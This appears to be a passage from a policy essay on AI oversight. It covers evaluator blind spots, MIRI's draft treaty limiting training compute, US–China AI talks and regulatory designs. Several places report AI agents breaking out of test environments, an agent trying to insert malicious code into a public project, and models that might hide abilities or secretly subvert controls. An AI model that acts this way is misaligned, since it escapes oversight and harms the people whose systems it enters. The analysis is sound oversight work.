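To find out how far a developer and an evaluator share errors, both would have to examine the same cases and record their findings before comparing them. A third party should plant faults in some of the cases. If each misses 20 of 100 planted faults, they would have about 4 misses in common by chance alone, so 12 would point to a shared blind spot.

It is harder to measure what share of real faults an evaluator catches, because nobody knows how many there are. The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake can be used here. If a developer finds 40 faults and an evaluator finds 30, with 20 on both lists, the evaluator has found half of the developer's faults. Assuming that it also found half of all the faults, there are 60 in total, and 10 that neither has found. But if the two share blind spots, the evaluator will have found less than half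 of the faults that the developer missed, and more than 10 remain. The planted faults give an idea of how much to raise the estimate, at least for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

No developer or evaluator seems to publish such counts. The Hugging Face reports can't supply them, because OpenAI had the outsiders' findings while writing its own account. Irregular held back its report until its customers had commented publicly, so that report isn't an independent list either. Developers also have an obvious reason to be reluctant to publish the counts, which would be a record of what their staff had overlooked.

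Anthropic's search of its test runs comes closest to a test of this. The company published the number of runs it reviewed and the number in which it found a break-in, and it said in July that it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. METR already knows about the six runs Anthropic found, so any others it found would be ones Anthropic had missed.

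## How much would an AI treaty depend on the judgement of its staff?

Outside evaluators mostly advise, but the staff of an AI treaty could decide which models anyone may train. The most detailed proposal for such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Its researchers want to prevent superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, because they expect that building it with present methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues republished in conference proceedings in July 2026.

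The draft replaces a lot of judgement with counting, but someone still has to choose the numbers, notice when they are out of date, and decide when the restrictions can end.

### What the draft would restrict

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two governments would form an Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. The council would appoint the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body and could veto its staff's decisions. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join, because they think a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if only the United States paused, and that somebody else might catch up within a couple of years if both countries did.

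The main limits apply to training. They count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

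The ban would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

To prevent secret training, the draft also controls chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Governments would keep a register of these chips and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a smaller, unmonitored cluster would be slow.

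These limits would soon fail if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less compute. Past trends suggest that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty starts would take 10²² a little over four years later, and anyone with 16 H100s could train a model with that ability in a week without telling anybody. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or greatly reduce the compute needed to train them, as well as research that would undermine verification. Work on medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue.

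Members would check on each other through their intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers, and challenge inspections at short notice. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an accused government would have five days to answer. Penalties would start with trade restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could launch a cyber or military attack on a facility that is developing superintelligence. The council would have to approve challenge inspections, and it acts only by consensus, which seems to let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state has no right to block an inspection.

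### Which tasks are counting and which are judging?

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they count FLOP as the best available substitute.

| Area | Mostly counting | Mostly judging |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adding up FLOP, checking that reports arrive | Whether a model shows worrying abilities |
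| Chips | Matching serial numbers to the register, measuring a site's power use | Whether a gap in the records means hidden chips |
| Research | Checking code against a list of approved techniques | What belongs on the list, and which research is dangerous |
| Limits | Applying them | When to change them |
| Enforcement | Checking whether a government answered within five days | Whether the evidence justifies sanctions or force |
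| Ending the halt | Almost nothing | Whether developers can now build superintelligence safely |

Two of the draft's rules reduce the need for staff judgement. The first treats AI development that exceeds the limits without permission as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 would have treated an unauthorised uranium mine in much the same way. The second requires a facility to shut down if staff cannot confirm what its chips are doing, so they don't need to decide whether its owners are honest.

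Limits on research are harder to express as a number. The draft restricts training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities" towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing they need, and staff have to decide what counts as "significantly" or "dramatically". Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. That is few enough to keep track of, but the people competent to judge which projects are dangerous would mostly come from the same group or have learnt the subject from it.

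### What inspectors could count today

Inspectors could start with the largest sites almost immediately. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A thousand H100s would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 price and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. So a cluster that intelligence agencies might not find is big enough to break the ban. It would be much less useful for training a giant model, because a run a hundred times larger would take more than three years on the same chips. Hidden chips matter most if research keeps making small runs more powerful.

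Once inspectors have found the chips, they still have to work out how the chips are being used. A company may use them to run an old model for its customers, which the draft allows, or to train a new one. At first, inspectors would probably need continual physical access to tell the difference. Chips that could report on their own use and withstand tampering by a competent state would take two to five years to develop, according to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues still considered right in late 2025. Less secure versions might take only months. If governments already knew where the chips were, Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit them in one to two years.

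Many of the confidential checks that Baker, Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2025 are not ready either. Registers, power readings, site visits and interviews could begin now, but checking what the chips are computing without exposing secrets needs new technology. Until that technology exists, the two governments would have to either let rival inspectors close to their secrets or accept weaker evidence.

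### When a smaller run does more

Suppose the parties most want to prevent a model that can develop its own successor without human help. Training one with known methods would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the banned level of 10²⁴. A company then finds a training method that cuts the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2, which is one estimate of the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training the dangerous model now takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the limit, so an accurate count would show no violation.

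The inspectors on site have the first chance to notice a new technique. They compare the company's code with the list of approved techniques and refuse the run if they find something new. A wholly new kind of model is easy to spot, but a different way of choosing the training data or an unusual combination of approved techniques is harder. The draft counts data selection as a technique, so somebody has to decide whether a change in how data is chosen is a new technique or a routine adjustment. Engineers at AI companies make such adjustments all the time, and an inspector who used to be one of them might approve the change as routine.

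Staff who monitor the run have the next chance. They can ask for copies of the partly trained model, test them, and order a pause. But to find the ability, they have to look for it. The industry is used to abilities growing with the size of the training run, and models of this size have not been dangerous before. Staff with that expectation might give this model only the tests they give other small models. If one score came out surprisingly high, they might assume that the test questions had leaked into the training data, which does happen.

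Industry experience could also help. Someone who has trained large models knows roughly how fast a model's errors should fall during a run, and might be the first to notice when a model is learning too quickly. Outsiders would bring fewer assumptions but might not recognise that sign.

If somebody does raise the alarm, the draft lets the director-general lower the limit at once, but only for 30 days. After that, both governments have to approve the change. If the inventor is an American company, Washington may prefer the old limit and could restore it by vetoing the change. Chinese inspectors could still block individual runs that use the method by refusing to approve them.

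Using inspectors from rival countries should reduce leniency, but it does less to prevent errors that both sides share. American and Chinese AI researchers, for example, read many of the same papers and so may make some of the same mistakes.

Some improvements to AI models would involve no training run for monitors to inspect. The list of approved techniques covers only methods that change a model's weights, which leaves out others such as better instructions. If a company wrote software that brought out a forbidden ability in an old model, monitors would see a permitted model doing permitted work. The restrictions on research might apply, but only if somebody recognised the research as dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the size of a training run has become a less complete guide to what a model can do, because some recent models improve by doing more computing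 when they answer a question.

### Who decides that the danger has passed?

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions but leave the details open. Alignment researchers would need a several-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve. Experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. An internationally monitored project would then proceed cautiously.

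Agreement even among many experts is weak evidence if they share a blind spot. The researchers' track record would also come mostly from models small enough to be legal, and success with those might not carry over to a far more capable one. Staff who have spent twenty years enforcing a halt may also make the opposite mistake and be slow to admit that it is no longer necessary. The think tank NIPP similarly accuses arms-control officials of clinging to failed treaties.

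The staff could not lift the restrictions by themselves, because both governments would have to agree. But political leaders can't evaluate alignment methods, so they would ask the same small group of experts.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The existing arrangements between the United States and China are far more modest. The two governments held an official AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024, then none for more than two years (Xiao of Tsinghua University, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. That September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg,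 2026). Days later the presidents agreed to set up a channel for such notices (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House said their new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Published accounts describe the presidents' talks but no separate session of officials, so the dialogue itself may not have met. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times'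 *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced did not appear in any written statement. Bessent's spoken version also leaves its scope unclear. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes a single sentence in which he said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should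 not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a computer that decides which lorry to repair, while the second might leave out a small drone strike. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

Under MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, the two countries would open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs before negotiating any limits. The channel agreed in September is part of that early stage. Neither government has yet promised to disclose its chips or training runs, so inspectors would have no disclosed chips or runs to count.

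### Why reporting an incident takes judgement

Even a simple agreement such as a hotline requires somebody to decide when to use it. Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

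Two incidents from summer 2026 show how much the choice of test matters. The Hugging Face break-in meets Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. The AISI agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project would probably meet neither, because the maintainer refused the code and nobody was harmed. But another government might learn more from that near miss than from a bigger accident of a familiar kind.

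If the threshold for sending a notice is low, countries will send many, and each could reveal to a rival what a country's models can do or where its defences are weak. Officials may also stop reading them carefully. A high threshold limits the channel to emergencies, when the other country may already think it is under attack.

Even with an agreed definition, staff would have to decide within hours whether an agent had acted without instructions and how much harm it might do. Triolo expects this to need dedicated technical staff. Some of them would presumably have worked where agents often stray during tests, and people who see minor escapes every week can come to regard them as normal. Both governments would first need companies to report incidents to them, and Anthropic took months to notice its models' first break-in.

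The choice of delegates affects what each side can learn. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the 2024 Geneva meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The Americans were equipped to explain how a model might fail, while the Chinese officials were equipped to discuss what a government might promise. Bessent and He are senior enough to make commitments, but they have to rely on advisers for the technical facts.

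### Is a treaty worth attempting?

One argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, is that international law cannot prevent extinction, because weapons treaties can survive some violations but a ban on superintelligence might fail completely the first time somebody broke it. Scher and colleagues take this argument seriously. They point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they consider even one such failure with superintelligence intolerable.

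A treaty could still reduce the danger a great deal. As an invented example, suppose the chance that somebody secretly builds a disastrous system is 3% a year without a treaty and 1% with one. Over 20 years, the treaty would reduce the total chance from about 46% to about 18%, which is still terrible. Better verification that cut the yearly chance to 0.2% would bring the total down to about 4%. The example shows why the objection is a better argument against relying on a treaty alone than against having one.

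The draft relies on force to stop a determined violator. But attacking a data centre in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat is credible mainly against weaker countries. Staff who mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret project could also help start an unnecessary war.

Some sceptics want to see exact treaty text before they will discuss the idea, and a government about to sign is entitled to it. But two governments that have not decided whether to limit training can hardly settle the legal definition of an AI chip, which MIRI's draft leaves to an annex. Exact numbers also go out of date quickly. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, then by late 2026 a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model roughly as capable as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. However, the staff will later have to decide whatever the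 negotiators leave vague.

China's political system makes some of the draft's checks less reliable. Each country would have an agency to enforce the limits on research, but China's would answer to the same Communist Party leadership as any secret state project, so other countries would give its reports little weight. A Chinese engineer who told an international body about such a project would take an enormous personal risk, and it took a defector to reveal the scale of the Soviet germ-weapons programme. The draft also demands outside access to training processes and model weights, which Chatham House thinks Beijing cannot accept.

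However, the Chinese government could probably register and move chips faster than the American government. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might have to take private property for public use and compensate the owners, who could fight it in court. They also admit that the country would be giving up its lead in AI. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so for now the political obstacles are at least as large there as in China.

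Chatham House nevertheless argues for preparing treaty texts before a crisis, and the MIRI researchers wrote theirs partly for that purpose. If Leicht is right that international agreements follow accidents, a government with a finished draft will have far more influence than one that starts writing afterwards. But leaders in a hurry might sign a limit on training runs without noticing that it does almost nothing to limit software improvements to existing models.

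## Which institutional designs reduce shared error, and what do they cost?

Aviation, banking and nuclear power have all had regulators who thought like the people they regulated. Governments have tried many remedies, mostly to prevent favouritism or timidity, so there is less evidence on how well these remedies deal with honest mistakes that regulators and industry share.

### Accident investigators who don't regulate

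The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't certify aircraft, so it has no approvals to defend. In 1996 a Boeing 747, TWA Flight 800, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. The Federal Aviation Administration and the manufacturers had long accepted that fuel tanks would sometimes contain explosive vapour, and they relied on keeping sparks out. The board thought this was not enough and asked the agency to require less flammable tanks as well. Industry advisers twice said that would cost too much. The agency's engineers then developed a cheaper system that pumps nitrogen-rich air into the tank, and the agency issued a rule in 2008.

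This is good evidence that a separate investigator can overturn an assumption that a regulator shares with its industry. But it took 230 deaths and twelve years, because the board can only make recommendations. The board also needs the industry's knowledge, so manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations. RAND researchers warned in 2000 that these companies have a conflict of interest because they face lawsuits after a crash. An investigator of AI accidents would probably need the developers' help too. It would also have to learn as much as possible from near misses if the worst accident could kill everyone.

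### Limits on how long inspectors stay

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons limits most of its staff to seven years of service, so a group of veterans can't impose its habits for decades. But if everyone stays the full seven years and hiring is steady, the average inspector has only three and a half years' experience there, and one in seven leaves each year. Member states have had to make exceptions so that the organisation could keep or rehire some of its experts.

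The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a milder version. It usually stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant and moves them after seven years at most, to keep them from getting too close to the people they inspect. The commission keeps the inspectors' general experience but loses their knowledge of that plant, and the inspectors' families have to move.

Rotating inspectors doesn't help when the replacement shares the predecessor's mistaken belief. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. Resident inspectors had known about acid deposits in the building for years, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry both believed that acid on such a hot surface would dry into harmless crystals. A new inspector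 would have learnt the same.

### Waiting periods and better pay

Since 2005, American law has made senior bank examiners wait a year before they join a bank they have recently examined. Judging by studies of the revolving door, the wait could make examiners less lenient but also less hard-working, and it doesn't change their beliefs.

Higher pay seems to attract better applicants. In 2011 the Mexican government advertised public jobs at 5,000 pesos a month in some randomly chosen places and 3,750 in others. The higher salary attracted people who scored better on tests and were no less public-spirited. Raising pay may do less for the honesty of existing staff. After Ghana doubled police salaries in 2010, officers took larger bribes from lorry drivers.

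Matching AI companies' pay would be expensive. If Britain's AI Security Institute paid 100 technical staff £1 million each, their salaries would cost £100 million, more than its whole budget of £66 million. It might reduce shared error more cheaply by hiring good statisticians, security engineers and biologists, whose other employers pay less than AI companies do.

### An evaluation office inside the institution

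The IMF set up its Independent Evaluation Office in 2001. Its director serves a single term and can't join the IMF's staff afterwards, and most of its employees come from outside the IMF. The office chooses its own subjects and reports to the board, which allowed it to blame groupthink for the IMF's failure to warn of the 2008 financial crisis. The office costs less than 1% of the IMF's budget.

It is harder to show that the office changes what the IMF does. In September 2010 the IMF made regular examinations of the financial sector compulsory for 25 major financial centres, but that was a few months before the office published its evaluation, so the crisis probably had more to do with the change than the evaluation did. An outside review in 2018 found that the IMF needed to follow up the office's recommendations better. An evaluation office also mostly reviews past work, which is little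 use if the first big mistake is irreversible.

### Dissent and other disciplines

After the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to argue against its own conclusions. Israeli newspapers have reported that the unit's head warned of trouble from Hamas in the weeks before the attack of October 2023. If so, the unit worked as intended, but its superiors didn't act on its warning.

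Experiments moderately support assigning someone to dissent. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that groups usually decided better with a devil's advocate than when they simply followed an expert's recommendation. But in experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, people thought of more and better solutions after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing someone playing a part. Hearing an assigned critic sometimes led them to think of more arguments for what they already believed. An agency would therefore do better to hire someone who disagrees than to assign the role to a loyal colleague. Keeping that person on and listening to them is harder, since most of their objections will turn out to be wrong.

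Hiring people from other disciplines makes real disagreement more likely, as when physicists challenged the World Health Organization about airborne spread. The main drawback is that work takes longer, because people from different fields have to explain basic ideas to each other. They may also never agree on what counts as evidence.

### Inspectors from the other side

Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have sent inspectors to check each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency called ABACC. Like the American and Soviet missile inspectors, these inspectors know the technology, since most work for nuclear bodies at home, and they have no reason to overlook the other country's violations.

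Neither Brazil nor Argentina has built a nuclear bomb, but their inspections of each other may only have confirmed a decision both governments had already made. Their presidents had begun visiting each other's secret plants in the 1980s, before the inspections started. The main drawback of using inspectors from a rival country is that they see secrets. They may also still make the same technical mistakes as the people they inspect.

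### Triggers fixed in advance

In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses much bigger. Congress then limited regulators' choice with a 1991 law that normally requires them to close or take control of a bank within 90 days once its capital falls to 2% of its assets.

Such a trigger works only if it is tied to the right number. Silicon Valley Bank was well above the official capital minimums when it collapsed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had lost heavily on bonds as interest rates rose, but the rules let it leave most of those losses out of its capital ratios. A fixed trigger protects against officials who hesitate, but not against the blind spots of the people who chose it. It will also sometimes force action when nothing is wrong.

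Some triggers also take judgement to apply. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed that threshold. Two well-informed organisations could look at the same models and disagree about whether they had crossed it. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty on superintelligence would be much easier to apply, but it measures the danger less directly.

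### Who controls the evaluators inside AI companies?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who hires an auditor. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke when the true figure was about 59%. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator, which assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less. Most of the auditors presumably knew the truth, so the experiment is better evidence about dishonesty than about blind spots. Still, an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to look hard for dishonesty or blind spots.

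Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR laptops, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessors have, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's employees can talk to them much as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements, and rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company.

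OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to. In September, Altman had promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says it falls well short of that promise.

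| Evaluator | Task | Main limit on its independence |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in set categories |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Embedded evaluation | Anthropic pays it and is its business partner |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly subvert controls | Needs OpenAI's attestation or its own proof to publish what employees tell it |
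| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | OpenAI agreed to a narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Study of models' inner workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Anthropic, by contrast, funds Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory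 while doing other significant business with it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, thezvi notes. Both schemes are voluntary, so either company can decline to renew an evaluator it finds troublesome.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

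Few results had come out by December. On 5 November METR published two reports on Anthropic, from a project that had begun before the embedded scheme. METR concluded that the company's public risk report from August had understated how fast AI development was accelerating, so outside review did add something. But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That argument is reasonable, and it applies to nearly everything an evaluator might learn about the speed of AI development. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will last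 until at least mid-March 2027.

### The accord and the state laws

Under the White House accord of September 2026, each signatory promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord did not create a government-appointed auditor or settle on one method of testing, so each company can choose its auditor and much of how it is tested. An independent committee of the company's board is supposed to receive the auditor's reports and make sure that managers fix any problems. That should help when managers would rather ignore the auditor, but the committee will also need advice on which problems are serious. In December, the signatories were still agreeing to hire auditors by the end of the month.

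The companies also promised to meet and set common standards. Shared standards would make results easier to compare but could also spread one company's mistake to all of them. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Some states have begun to do so, Illinois with an audit law and California with a registry of auditors. A legal duty to have an audit stops a company from skipping it when it expects bad results. A registry can help keep out auditors who are incompetent or have conflicts of interest, if somebody checks the entries and can remove auditors. But if companies choose their own auditor, they can still choose the most lenient one on the list. The Gujarat regulator avoided this by choosing the auditor at random, and a state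 with a registry could do the same. However, so few organisations can evaluate a frontier model that a random draw might often pick one of the same three or four.

### Would a market in regulators help?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose creating many more such organisations in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Governments would set targets, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators. Every company covered by the rules would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. For example, a bank regulator might build software that continually samples transactions. One regulator could hold licences in many countries, which would spread its methods without a treaty.

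The proposal is meant to solve two problems. Legislatures can't write technical rules fast enough, and when industry bodies write them instead, they end up making choices about values that voters should control. Under this scheme, elected governments would choose the goals and leave the methods to specialists.

Capture could move from the public regulator to the private one, because a company picks and pays its regulator, as the Gujarat factories did. To guard against this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit private regulators against its own targets. It could refuse a licence to any that failed, so a private regulator would have much more to lose than one client's fee.

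The threat of losing its licence deters a regulator less when it has fewer clients. Suppose each client pays the same fee, a strict decision would lose the regulator one client, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator it caught being lenient. Leniency then pays if the chance of being caught is below 1 in 20 for a regulator with 20 clients, or below 1 in 4 for one with four. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the threat would be weakest where a mistake could do the most damage.

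The government also has to notice when a regulator is too lenient. It can count car accidents or fraudulent payments every month, but it can't count catastrophes that haven't happened yet, and if it shares the regulator's blind spot, it will renew the licence. Bova and colleagues modelled such a market and likewise found that it needs a vigilant public regulator. They also asked whether AI companies might buy up the new regulators, and OpenAI's reported interest in Goodfire makes that easier to imagine. The scheme looks promising for everyday uses of AI, but for frontier models it would probably still need a public body with much of the expertise the scheme was meant to replace.

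### Which tasks need people from the industry?

An evaluator has to understand the evidence and notice what is wrong with it. Suppose a developer has missed 100 hazards. A former colleague understands 90% of the relevant material but shares so many of the developer's assumptions that they notice only 40% of the hazards in it, and so finds 36. An outsider would notice 60% but understands only 30% of the material, and so finds 18. If the former colleague explains enough for the outsider to understand 80%, the outsider finds 48. Pairing them therefore finds more hazards than using either alone, as long as the former colleague can explain the material without passing on the developer's assumptions.

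Many tasks don't need a pair.

| Task | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Finding what a developer left out of its account of training | People who have recently trained large models |
| Judging whether a model hid an ability during a test | Researchers from companies or universities |
| Checking that test machines are offline | Any competent security engineer |
| Estimating the harm from a pathogen or a power cut | Biologists, grid engineers |
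| Checking whether a company followed its own safety rules | Auditors and lawyers, with some technical help |
| Checking dates, chips and reports against a list | Clerks and ordinary inspectors |
| Deciding how much risk the public should bear | Elected politicians, or a panel of citizens |

As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety rules. Checking this is one of the easier tasks to give to people with no ties to the industry, so a government short of AI engineers could start with it and keep its few engineers for the work in the first two rows of the table.

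AI engineers' technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. A chemical weapons inspector's knowledge of nerve agents is still useful after seven years, but someone who left an AI company in 2023 has never trained a model like the ones they would now inspect. An AI agency would therefore lose less technical knowledge from a limit on tenure than the chemical weapons inspectorate does. But it would have to keep replacing its engineers with new ones from the companies, who would bring the industry's latest methods and assumptions.
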